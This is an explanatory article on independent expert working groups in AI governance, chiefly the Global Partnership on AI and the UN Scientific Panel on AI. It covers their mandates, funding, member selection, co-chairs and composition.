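# Independent expert working groups in AI governance: members, commissioned research and public reports

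## What an expert working group is and how the model came to AI

An expert working group is a standing or temporary group of appointed specialists that studies a question and advises governments but cannot issue binding rules. Governments turn to such groups when a subject changes faster than their officials can follow, or when they want an outside judgement to show the public. In artificial intelligence (AI), the fullest example is the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020. Its experts worked in groups and published their reports. Each group had two co-chairs, who set its agenda and spoke for it. In 2024 the Partnership merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies.

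### What such a group can and cannot do

The members of an expert working group can choose what evidence to examine, commission research, publish findings and recommend measures, but they cannot require companies to test products or ministers to read their reports. The Partnership's governments set out each body's duties in its *Terms of Reference* (2022), which state that taking part creates no legally binding rights or obligations in domestic or international law.

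Unlike an expert working group, a regulator can investigate a firm, order it to change what it does, and apply binding regulation, meaning legal duties that an authority or court can enforce, usually with penalties. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, also lacks these powers, but its committees agree technical specifications detailed enough for an auditor to check a company against them. Companies follow these specifications voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. An expert working group can recommend that somebody write a standard, but nobody can certify a product against the group's report.

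Committees of government delegates are easy to confuse with expert groups because the delegates may know the subject just as well. But delegates present their government's position, while members of an expert working group give their personal opinions. The Partnership's experts took part as individuals and did not represent a country or an employer, even when a government had nominated them. The UK Government's *AI Council Terms of Reference* likewise defined that council as a non-statutory committee of independent members, set up to advise government.

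Some bodies mix the two types. One committee on equality and AI at the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, had eight state representatives and six independent experts. The OECD's network of AI experts sits within a structure of government bodies headed by a council of ambassadors, according to the network's terms of reference (2024).

### From International Panel to Global Partnership

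The idea for the Partnership came from Canada and France. On 7 June 2018 the two governments issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which called for an international study group on AI. They wanted the group to include government experts and recognised specialists from science, industry and civil society, to have a small permanent staff and to work independently. A task force was to report on the details by the end of the year, and the results would go to the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies.

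In December 2018, at a G7 conference on AI, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and ministers from Canada and France announced a mandate for what they now called the International Panel on AI (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019). Under the mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel would produce reports and assessments at its members' request, set up working groups, and carry out analysis to guide AI policy.

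The name echoed that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reported in January 2020 that the founders had taken the IPCC as their model. Two United Nations agencies created the IPCC in 1988. Scientists volunteer to assess the published literature for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. Governments then approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for any of them to disown the findings later. The Canadian and French plan borrowed the IPCC's pairing of independent experts with governments that request and receive their work.

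The United States objected to the group. Lynne Parker, then the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that it "could be too heavy-handed" and seemed likely to duplicate the work of the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and AI principles that more than 40 countries had endorsed. By January 2020 the other six G7 members supported the group, which Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, described as "a common consensus but for one country."

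The United States reversed its position that spring and joined the Partnership. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the group as a democratic counterweight to China's use of AI for surveillance, in an Associated Press story that Inquirer Technology ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020). He also said that a year of negotiation had changed the group's scope, and that American officials had worked to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

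The founding texts partly support Kratsios's account. The 2018 mandate listed eight possible themes, including "Governance, Laws and Justice". Four working groups started in 2020. Three covered responsible AI, data governance and the future of work, all close to themes on the 2018 list. The fourth covered innovation and commercialisation, and no group took up law. These differences fit his account, but they prove little by themselves because the 2018 list was only illustrative. How far the experts could go into policy remained in dispute for years.

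Secondary accounts disagree on the dates of some G7 presidencies. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) puts Canada's in 2017 and France's in 2018, but the G7's own *Science and Technology Ministers' Declaration on COVID-19* (2020) gives 2018 and 2019. The United States held the presidency in 2020, according to the White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020).

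Brookings also attributes the new name to American membership, but that cannot be the cause, because the name was in use nine months before the United States joined. Canada was still writing "International Panel" in May 2019. On 26 August 2019 the G7 leaders and four guest countries acknowledged "the Global Partnership on AI" in the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019). American objections may well have prompted the change, since the US president was one of the leaders at Biarritz. Brookings says the Trump administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change, but its account is the only evidence here for that motive.

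The G7 science and technology ministers agreed to launch the Partnership on 28 May 2020, and the Associated Press reported it as launched that day. But the 15 founders published the founding document, the *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), on 15 June. The founders were the G7 countries, the EU, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, the Republic of Korea, Singapore and Slovenia. They asked the experts to look first at how AI could help in the response to COVID-19.

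### The structure of 2020

An organisation chart in the Partnership's *General Introduction* (2020) shows six kinds of body, and the Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) describe who sat in each and what they did.

| Body | Who sat in it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers or deputy ministers of all members | Gave strategic direction and took the final decisions, including on new members |
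| Steering committee | Five government and six non-government representatives | Turned the council's direction into work plans and set up working groups |
| Experts' plenary | All the experts, 100 to 150 people | Met at least once a year and drew annual reports and recommendations from the groups' projects |
| Four working groups | Experts assigned by theme | Studied the questions and ran the projects |
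| Two support centres | Staff of institutes in Montreal and Paris | Organised the experts' meetings and supported their projects |
| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Served the council and the steering committee |

The secretariat supported governments, while nationally funded institutes called support centres ran projects and provided staff for the expert groups. The Montreal centre covered responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, at the French research institute Inria, covered the future of work and innovation. Brookings later blamed this arrangement for much of the Partnership's trouble over money and control.

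Canada and France had largely drawn up this structure before the United States joined, though the Americans may have narrowed its task. In a draft fact sheet for the *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, the French government had already outlined an annual high-level meeting, a steering committee, working groups, a secretariat and a yearly gathering of experts. Canada and Quebec announced the Montreal centre on 6 September 2019, according to the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd, 2020). President Emmanuel Macron named the Paris centre and the OECD secretariat that October, according to *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*, a notice published by FCC Singapore.

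The steering committee was the only place where governments and experts made decisions together. At first, the non-government members had a majority of one. The revised terms of 2022 added a seat for an emerging or developing country, giving each side six seats. They also required a two-thirds majority if anyone objected to a proposal, so neither side could carry a disputed decision alone. The committee's power was limited because it sat below the council, where only governments voted.

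From 2020 to 2024, "plenary" in the Partnership meant the experts' plenary, a meeting of all the experts formally called the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary. Since 2024 it has meant the members' plenary, in which governments decide and experts only observe. In a 2021 document, "the plenary approved the report" therefore means that independent experts approved it, while in a 2025 document it means that governments did.

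### One question on its way through the layers

The first project of the Responsible AI group, the working group on the responsible development, use and governance of AI, shows how these bodies related to one another. The group asked, roughly, what was already under way to make AI responsible and which of those efforts deserved international support.

Governments chose the theme when they named the four groups in June 2020. Canada and France then invited two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the French roboticist Raja Chatila. The wording of the question came from the experts. The group had 32 of them, from more than 15 countries, and they spent about a month refining their mission and what they would deliver, as Bengio and Chatila wrote in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on Responsible AI*. They settled on three tasks:

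- to catalogue existing initiatives, such as methods for finding bias in AI systems, and audits and certificates that test whether a system deserves trust;
- to analyse the promising ones that could gain from cooperation across borders and sectors;
- to recommend new initiatives and explain how somebody could carry them out.

The experts planned to have an outside organisation do some of this work. They opened a tender, in which organisations bid to do a defined piece of work, and set a deadline of 20 September 2020. The report was due in December, which left the winner under three months. The group needed help because its members had limited time. The Partnership expected each expert to volunteer six to eight hours a month for meetings. Across 32 people that comes to between 190 and 260 hours a month, little more than one full-time employee could supply, and most of it would go on discussion.

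The group was to report to the experts' plenary, which first met that December at a summit in Montreal. The council made the decisions. Trudeau and Macron opened its first meeting on 4 December 2020, according to India Education Diary's *UNESCO joins Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence as observer*. The ministers did not have to adopt the experts' recommendations. Under the 2022 terms, they "welcome" and discuss the experts' reports and may, when they think it appropriate, issue a public statement or recommendation based on them.

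Those later terms also made the process for taking up new questions more formal. Working groups proposed projects, the steering committee assembled them into a work plan, and government representatives approved the plan. Experts could no longer start work on a question without the governments' consent.

### The merger of 2024 and other expert groups

In June 2024 the Partnership's governments agreed to combine it with the OECD's AI work and keep its name. Under the Partnership's merger concept note (2024), all OECD countries and all existing members take part on an equal footing. The members' plenary became the main working body. It decides by consensus, whereas the old council could overrule a minority by vote. It also approves reports and declassifies them, which is the formal decision to publish. Co-chairs of expert groups and the support centres, which numbered three after Tokyo was added,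 may speak there but not take part in decisions. The experts' plenary merged with the OECD's own network into a single expert community. Membership had grown from 15 founders to 29 by the time of the merger, according to Brookings. In mid-2026 the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* listed 46 countries and the EU, with over 500 experts.

Governments have set up other expert groups on AI, which differ in who sponsors them and how closely they are tied to the law. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed in 2018, wrote ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI before the EU had an AI law. The International AI Safety Report surveys the science of AI risks. About 100 experts write it under Bengio's chairmanship, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel, consists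 of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Its task is to assess existing research for all governments, which is closer to the IPCC's task than the Partnership's projects were. The scientific panel under the EU's AI Act also consists of independent experts, but it advises an authority that can fine companies, and it has a legal right to send that authority formal alerts about dangerous models.

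## Setting the mandate and paying for the work

Before a government appoints experts, it has to decide what they will produce, who may ask them questions and who will pay. These choices are hard to change because they determine which specialists volunteer and what they expect in return. The Partnership's founders only partly settled all three in 2020, and four years later its members abandoned much of the original design.

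### Evidence, advice or tools

A group that assesses evidence, such as the UN Panel, reads the existing research and reports what it shows and how certain the findings are. The main argument for this mandate is that governments that disagree about policy can often accept the same account of the facts. But the group does not recommend what to do, so its assessment may be of little help to a minister who has to act this year.

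A group may also recommend policy to governments, as the High-Level Expert Group did for the European Commission. This gives officials proposals to adopt or reject, and busy specialists are more willing to give their time if their work might change a law. The objection is that recommendations involve choices, such as how much cost to accept for how much safety, and voters can hold ministers, but not experts, to account for those choices.

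A group can also build practical tools, such as datasets, software or model contracts. CEIMIA, the institute that serves as the Montreal support centre, and the Centre for AI and Climate developed one called Weave with over £1.2 million from the British government. Weave is an open platform with more than 2 billion rows of electricity readings from over 2 million British homes, and people in more than 40 countries have downloaded data from it, according to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* for 2024–25. Users can find out fairly quickly whether a tool works by trying it. But the people who build tools mostly take policy as given. Weave, for example, helps researchers study electricity demand but does not address what energy policy should be.

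A working group can produce several kinds of output, but its sponsor has to rank them because they require different people and budgets. A dataset needs engineers and years of maintenance, while a policy recommendation needs lawyers, economists and a minister willing to consider it.

### What the experts expected

The Partnership never had a clear ranking. In the 2018 mandate, the Prime Minister of Canada promised analysis "to guide AI policy development". The draft fact sheet that the Canadian government published in May 2019 went further by having participating countries "commit to consider and advance" the International Panel's conclusions. It also listed governance as an example of a working group's subject. A specialist who read these papers could reasonably expect a say in policy.

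Many experts joined the Partnership believing they would recommend AI policy and take part in international policymaking, according to a Brookings commentary published in September 2024, two months after the merger. The United States and some large European countries had insisted from the outset that policy was the job of officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted the Partnership to supply technical tools for carrying out policy made elsewhere, under the slogan "from policy to practice". Brookings cites no interviews or survey for what the experts believed, but the founding papers make its account credible.

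The governments wrote into the 2022 terms of reference that the Partnership would concentrate on applying AI and implementing the OECD's principles, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". But they also gave it the task of assessing the scientific, technical and socio-economic information on AI's effects, in wording that closely follows the IPCC's statement of its own role. Projects were to inform members' policymaking, and working groups could make "practical recommendations". Experts could therefore cite the terms to support assessing evidence, advising ministers or writing software.

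The experts continued to address governments. The Partnership's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* of November 2022 included a chapter of strategic recommendations for members, and in the foreword the experts wrote, "The time to make progress on international governance frameworks is now."

The Partnership's motto of bridging the gap between theory and practice left its mandate unclear, because it can mean either bringing research to policymakers or turning finished policy into working products. When announcing the merger, the OECD (2024) described the goal as exchange between policymakers and leading experts on AI policy, while the experts described it as support for research and applied projects.

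### Eighteen projects

Brookings concludes that the confusion frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs", which made the Partnership less visible. Meanwhile, the OECD and its own expert network produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a programme for tracking AI incidents. Specialists who wanted their work to have an effect moved towards the OECD.

The experts gave a very different account in the Partnership's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), where they reported delivering 18 projects that year. Their chair, Inma Martinez, cited a series of workshops on standard licences for AI data and models as an example of "real solutions for real problems beyond policy". By then the experts' leaders had accepted the governments' view of the job, at least in public.

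The two accounts can both be true, because Brookings was judging usefulness and the experts were counting projects. In the experts' figure of 18, "delivered" seems to mean that a project produced something during the year, not that it was finished, because the 2024 work plan listed 13 projects as continuing from 2023. CEIMIA provides some better evidence of usefulness, reporting that more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted results from its projects since 2021. But CEIMIA was counting its own successes, including some from projects outside the Partnership, and its count doesn't separate organisations that tried a tool once from those that rely on it.

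### Who may put questions to the group

If only governments can request reports, at least one government will want to read each one. The 2018 mandate followed this logic by having experts report at members' request. The argument for letting experts choose their own topics is that they may notice a problem before officials know to ask about it. Martinez wrote that in 2022 some of the Partnership's groups had already planned work on generative AI (systems that produce text or images), before the G7 asked for help with the subject in May 2023.

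The 2022 terms combined the two approaches in a yearly cycle. The country due to chair the council next proposed the following year's themes, drawing on suggestions from the experts' plenary, and ministers approved them. This process was slow. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, eight days after the council had met in Tokyo.

American representatives then asked Martinez to change course and provide a quick analysis. In January 2023 she called together the support centres and the co-chairs. On 15 May they held an open meeting where experts answered governments' questions about generative AI. Later that week the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and called on the Partnership to run practical projects on the subject. The experts presented their response in Kyoto on 9 October, more than ten months after ChatGPT appeared.

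Martinez said the experts had been able to react because she happened to have a direct relationship with one member government. She asked for a regular procedure, and by the end of 2023 the governments had approved a faster route for new projects. Until then, a country whose officials did not know the chair had little chance of getting an urgent question onto the agenda.

Governments' stated priorities also did not reliably predict their interest in the work. Members had named climate change as one of the Partnership's four priorities. But when the support centres organised a workshop in Montreal in September 2023 for governments and experts to design projects together, they cancelled the climate track because too few people were interested.

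### Why national centres caused trouble, and what speaks for them

Brookings traces much of the Partnership's weakness to the centres in Montreal and Paris. The centres organised all the substantive work, so two countries in effect oversaw it, and other members had no clear way to contribute. Those members came to see the Partnership as belonging to its founders.

The arrangement also made it hard to raise money. Brookings calls it "nearly impossible" for one government to fund another government's centre. Paying an international organisation such as the OECD is easier, since most finance ministries already have budget lines and audit rules for that. A grant to a foreign institute usually needs a separate agreement, and a minister may have to explain to parliament why the money did not go to a domestic one.

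A government in Seoul or Ljubljana would have found it awkward to explain funding the Montreal centre, because its money would have gone partly to promoting Canada. When the Government of Canada (2019) and Quebec announced the centre, they promised up to C$15 million over five years, C$10 million of it federal. They asked it to analyse how to strengthen Canada's capacity to commercialise and adopt AI, and a Quebec minister spoke of expanding the province's "power of influence". One of the centre's five strategic objectives was to showcase the AI sectors of Quebec and Canada. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* to March 2024 states that 56 per cent of the projects it supported involved experts or organisations from Quebec or Canada. For 2024–25, CEIMIA put the share with a Canadian partner at 86 per cent. Canadian taxpayers were funding the centre and could fairly expect some return.

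Still, "nearly impossible" is too strong, because two foreign governments had given CEIMIA C$6.9 million by March 2024. The United Kingdom gave C$3.3 million for work on data justice and data trusts, and C$2.1 million over three years for the database that became Weave. Singapore gave C$1.5 million to test technologies that protect privacy. It may have helped that CEIMIA is a non-profit organisation and not a government department. But both donors were paying for particular projects, so their grants did little to solve the problem Brookings describes, which was how to fund the working groups as a whole.

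In 2022 the governments tried to widen the funding by letting members pay into a common pool of seed money or support single projects through the centres. The secretariat would run the pool once members had agreed the rules. For single projects, the centres had to announce any significant outside contribution in advance, and any member could block the collaboration by objecting. This veto protects a group from a company or country that wants to buy a convenient result, but it also lets one government stop work that all the others want.

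There is still a good case for national centres. A country can fund a project it wants without waiting for 28 others, and the staff gain experience in running international work. CEIMIA reports that C$3.5 million of its own seed money attracted another C$7.7 million in funding and partnerships. The centres were also less vulnerable when the Partnership's other arrangements failed. In May 2024, with the secretariat's future undecided, the Montreal and Paris centres held a second workshop in Paris for about 120 people from 24 countries. But only 14 of those countries were members, about half the membership.

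### The hosting agreement runs out

The OECD hosted the secretariat under a memorandum with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. No other member had signed it, although all of them were expected to help pay for the secretariat. During 2023 the members tried to negotiate a replacement but failed. The 2024 concept note gives no reason. They extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024, and a working group that began with 18 members met five times to look for a solution.

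In March 2024 the working group offered two options. The Partnership could keep its structure and move the secretariat away from the OECD, or it could merge with the OECD's AI work. Government representatives chose the merger the same day, but settling the details took until 26 June. Ministers then had two days to object, and silence counted as approval. Macron and Trudeau had met privately at that month's G7 summit before the merger was announced, according to Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024), so the two founders still seem to have had a special part in the decision.

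### The money before and after 2024

| Cost | Before the merger | Since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat | Equal voluntary shares, EUR 54,000 a year per member | Mainly the OECD's core budget, plus EUR 20,000 a year from each member that does not pay into it |
| Support centres | Their own governments | Their own governments |
| Projects | Basic funding from Canada and France, extra money project by project | The joint budget for the agreed programme; other sources for the centres' own projects |
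| Ministers' annual meeting | Mainly the host country | Mainly the host country |

With 29 members, the old shares would have raised about EUR 1.57 million a year (roughly USD 1.7 million at 2024 exchange rates) if everyone had paid in full. Brookings puts the minimum for a new international body at USD 5 to 7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Full payment would have given the secretariat about a quarter to a third of that minimum.

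But the secretariat was only part of the Partnership. Canada and Quebec also provided up to C$3 million a year (about USD 2.2 million) for the Montreal centre. That brings the total close to USD 4 million, not counting the Paris centre, so the Partnership may not have been far below the minimum. Its more serious problem was that its funding was insecure and came from few sources. To attract members, the founders had let them expect contributions to be small, voluntary or in kind, such as the loan of an official. Brookings blames the resulting uncertainty for high staff turnover.

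The 2024 work plan shows the consequences for projects. Of its 25 projects, 12 were new. The basic funding from Canada and France did not cover the new ones, so the experts invited member governments to sponsor them.

Since the merger, OECD countries have supported the Partnership through their ordinary contributions to the OECD. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists eight Partnership members from outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Each pays EUR 20,000 a year, for a total of EUR 160,000, which is less than 4 per cent of even the lower Brookings figure.

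The Partnership does not necessarily lack the other 96 per cent, because the Brookings figure is for a new body and the merged Partnership shares staff, meeting rooms and accounts with an existing organisation. The OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat, and Canada, France and Japan pay for the three centres, so the fee is closer to a subscription than to a share of the costs. The concept note gives no figure for the OECD's contribution, so it cannot be used to check whether total funding now reaches the Brookings minimum.

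The lower fee was also meant to help developing countries join. Equal shares gave every member the same standing, but EUR 54,000 is a far heavier burden for Senegal than for the United States, and the council could ease it only by granting exceptions. Audrey Plonk, a deputy director at the OECD, told Science|Business that the new structure should make joining cheaper for developing countries, and that "Africa is a focus". Two years later, the only non-OECD countries to have joined since the merger were Malta and Saudi Arabia, both rich, and Senegal was still the only African member. Cost was evidently not the only obstacle, and may not have been the main one.

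The merger also settled the dispute over policy and tools by separating the two. The OECD coordinates policy projects that governments have to agree on, and these carry the Partnership's name. The centres lead more exploratory work under a related brand, after giving members three weeks to comment. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine of the centres' projects in the 2026 work plan, including guidance for public bodies on sharing data. Experts now know which kind of work they are joining. However, the joint budget pays nothing towards the centres' projects, so members that felt little ownership of them before 2024 have no new reason to feel more.

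### Signs of a defective mandate

Most of these faults show up in a group's founding papers, its first work plan and its accounts, usually well before anyone complains in public. The following are worth looking for:

- The mission includes assessing, advising and building, and no sentence gives one of them priority or rules one out.
- Nobody can name the official who needs the first report, or the date by which that official needs it.
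- Governments promise to "welcome" the group's findings but not to answer them. A duty to reply in writing within a fixed time costs little, and its absence suggests that the sponsors have not decided what they want the advice for.
- An urgent question can reach the group only through somebody who knows the chair.
- The work plan contains projects without money, or projects that will outlast the agreement under which the staff are employed.
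- One or two members pay for most of the work, through institutes that also have the job of promoting their own country's industry.
- Annual reports give the number of projects and events but do not name anyone who used the results.

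## Choosing the members and co-chairs

Every way of choosing an expert working group's members sacrifices some expertise, independence or legitimacy with governments. The people who know most about a leading AI model usually work for the company that built it. Governments listen more to experts they have chosen themselves, but they may avoid choosing their critics.

### Ways to fill the seats

The Partnership relied mostly on government nomination. Its founding members designated experts for the Responsible AI group, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, recommended others, according to the Partnership's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2020). This method is quick. The group first met on 31 July 2020, less than seven weeks after the founders' joint statement. It also gives each government an expert whom its officials know and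 may listen to.

According to the group's report, its members acted "with full independence" of whoever had nominated them, but their terms did little to protect that independence. Inma Martinez, who chaired the experts' plenary, wrote in the Partnership's 2023 annual report that she had been confirmed for "one more year" as a government-nominated expert. Even if nobody mentions it, a yearly renewal gives experts some reason not to embarrass the ministry that nominated them.

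The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* invited anyone who did not work for the UN to apply for the UN Panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025. Applicants had to fill in a form in English and email a CV of up to three pages. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. An open call can reach specialists whom no ministry has heard of, and they can apply without their government's approval.

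Whoever cuts the list from 2,600 candidates to 40 gains the power that governments give up. UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The UN's *FAQ* lists the criteria as expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and sexes. It doesn't give their weights, so outsiders cannot tell how often balance decided between two candidates.

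A chair or a secretariat can also invite people. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats*, an essay on a personal blog, that Bengio had authority over the choice of writers and senior advisers for the International AI Safety Report. Invitation suits a report with a tight deadline, because the chair can assemble people who already work well together. But it can also lead to the same few people inviting one another. Kahl cites the sociologist Robert Merton's "Matthew effect", in which recognition attracts more recognition. When the British government appointed Bengio to chair the report, it listed his seat on a UN advisory board among his credentials. He now also co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel. Each body may have decided independently that he was the best person, or the later ones may have relied on the earlier appointments. Kahl concedes that outsiders can't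 tell which happened.

The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, has its member academies nominate people for its study panels. This keeps the choice among scientists, though it probably favours senior researchers over people from companies or campaign groups.

Sponsors mix these methods. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees for the UN Panel, and the General Assembly made the appointments. The UN has not said how many of the 40 members had a government's backing, so the selection may have been closer to government nomination than the term "open call" implies.

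### The argument over government influence

In September 2024, UN members decided to create the Panel as part of an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. They began negotiating the Panel's terms the following January, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in the talks, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that members disagreed most about their own influence over the Panel.

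Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for governments to influence the Panel. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, were precedents for the developing countries' position. In both, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve summaries, while experts stay responsible for the evidence.

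The objection is that such a process is slow and open to political pressure. An IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and Oweke himself writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. According to a UN transcript, Bengio similarly argued to journalists in July 2026 that facts get distorted when people mix them with preferences, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary as an example.

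The richer countries largely won. The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, and published it as the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its main provisions on the Panel are these:

- The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.
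- They summarise existing research on non-military AI in one annual report, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. They may add shorter briefs on particular themes.
- They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs.
- Candidates must disclose all conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must keep doing so.
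- States, companies and foundations may support the Panel with voluntary contributions, which have to be made public.

Governments have no part in approving the Panel's reports. They can question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, and they may reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at a review in 2027. This gives them some influence over the members, who serve until February 2029.

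Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. Oweke writes that they did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on many agencies. But the head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. These three bodies screened the candidates, so they now support the people they helped to select. The UN says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that no UN body reviews or approves the findings.

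Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*. The Assembly then appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the UN. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the Panel went far beyond what the UN was entitled and competent to do, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She was objecting to the UN having any such panel, so a different list of names would not have answered her objection.

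Ukraine supported the Panel but raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The only Russian on the list, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

The process thus gave the Panel wide legitimacy, but not in the United States, the most important country for AI. According to figures the co-chairs gave in July, it has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters.

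### Rules the members have to write themselves

The resolution does not set out how the Panel should make decisions. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text so that it would pass. In the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. The UN Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write such rules and apply them. The resolution also has no procedure for removing a member, replacing one who resigns or deciding when a declared interest is serious enough to disqualify someone.

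This gives the Panel a freedom its older counterparts lack, and its members used it to start quickly. Bengio described their arrangements to the Assembly in June, in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members formed seven working groups on themes they chose together, and ranked the groups they wanted to join. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say in its decisions. Anyone could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts. After a meeting in Madrid in April, at least one volunteer from each group joined a small editorial team for urgent decisions, and any member could sit in.

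These arrangements organise the work, but they do not settle what happens when members disagree. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues asked the Panel to publish what counts as consensus and how it treats minority views (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). Virginia Dignum had herself belonged to the Responsible AI group in 2020 and later to the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel.

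### What the co-chairs do

With so few written rules, much depends on the two co-chairs. They run meetings, draw up the agenda, keep the members to a timetable and present the results. In the Responsible AI group, the co-chairs were Bengio and Raja Chatila, who asked the members which points they wanted to discuss and who also met the co-chairs of the other working groups to look for overlaps. In November 2020 they wrote to all members to ask who would join five proposed committees, on subjects from drug discovery to social media, so the members chose from a list that had already been narrowed down.

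Sponsors appoint two co-chairs partly to share this work and partly so that no single country or profession appears to control the group. For the Responsible AI group, Canada and France invited one co-chair from each of the two countries. They had proposed the Partnership and were paying for its support centres, so the choice reflected who had started the project more than any balance among the members. The UN's rule of one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country better suits a body that has to persuade both groups of countries.

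The UN Panel's members elected Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa, of the Philippines, as co-chairs on 3 March 2026. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Ressa is a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize and co-founded the news site Rappler. Election makes co-chairs answerable to their fellow members, whereas co-chairs invited by governments owe their position to those governments. But the members voted at their first meeting, when most of them did not know one another, and this must have favoured famous candidates.

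The co-chairs have the difficult job of speaking for 40 people. At the press briefing in July, reporters repeatedly asked what governments should do, and the co-chairs replied each time that the Panel makes no recommendations. When Ressa commented on citizens' responsibility, she said she was speaking for herself, "not as a panel chair". She also described the Panel's preliminary report as "the minimum we all agree on". But Tucker and colleagues point out that, according to the report, "no member endorses every point". The report was therefore a compromise, and some members may find parts of it too strong.

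Tucker and colleagues also observe that the report gives more space to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They complain that readers cannot tell whether the members ranked these subjects by weighing the evidence or whether the ranking reflects who the members were, though they do not question anyone's integrity. The seven working groups also covered jobs, human rights and child safety, so nobody kept those subjects off the agenda. But prominent members and co-chairs can influence the order and length of treatment without breaking any rule.

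### What the composition figures show

Sponsors usually answer questions about balance with percentages. The figures for the UN Panel in the last column come partly from the biographies in the UN's *Panel Members*, because the UN has published no breakdown by sector.

| | Responsible AI group, 2020 | Experts' plenary, 2023 | UN Panel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 150 | 40 |
| Women | 40% | 33% | 48% |
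| Universities and science | 63% | 56% | About 30 people mention an academic post |
| Business | 17% | 21% | 4 people have their main job at a large US technology company |
| Civil society | 13% (non-profits) | 8%, plus 2% from trade unions | No figure |
| Government and international organisations | 7% | 13% | No figure |
| Countries | 17, by place of work | No figure | 37, by nationality |

Academics dominate all three groups, partly because of their skills and partly because they have the time, since universities tend to count public service as part of the job. The UN group came much closer than the Partnership's to equal numbers of women and men, with 19 women among its 40 members.

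Percentages can make a sector seem better represented in a small group than it is. The public sector's 7 per cent of the Responsible AI group was two people. Trade unions' 2 per cent of the experts' plenary was about three people out of 150, although one of the Partnership's four working groups dealt entirely with the future of work.

A sector's share of the members also does not show which organisations they work for. The 17 per cent from business in the Responsible AI group were five people, who worked for OpenAI, DeepMind, IBM, the French defence and electronics company Thales, and the drone company Trumbull Unmanned. No one came from the ordinary businesses that buy and use AI systems, such as hospitals, banks or shops.

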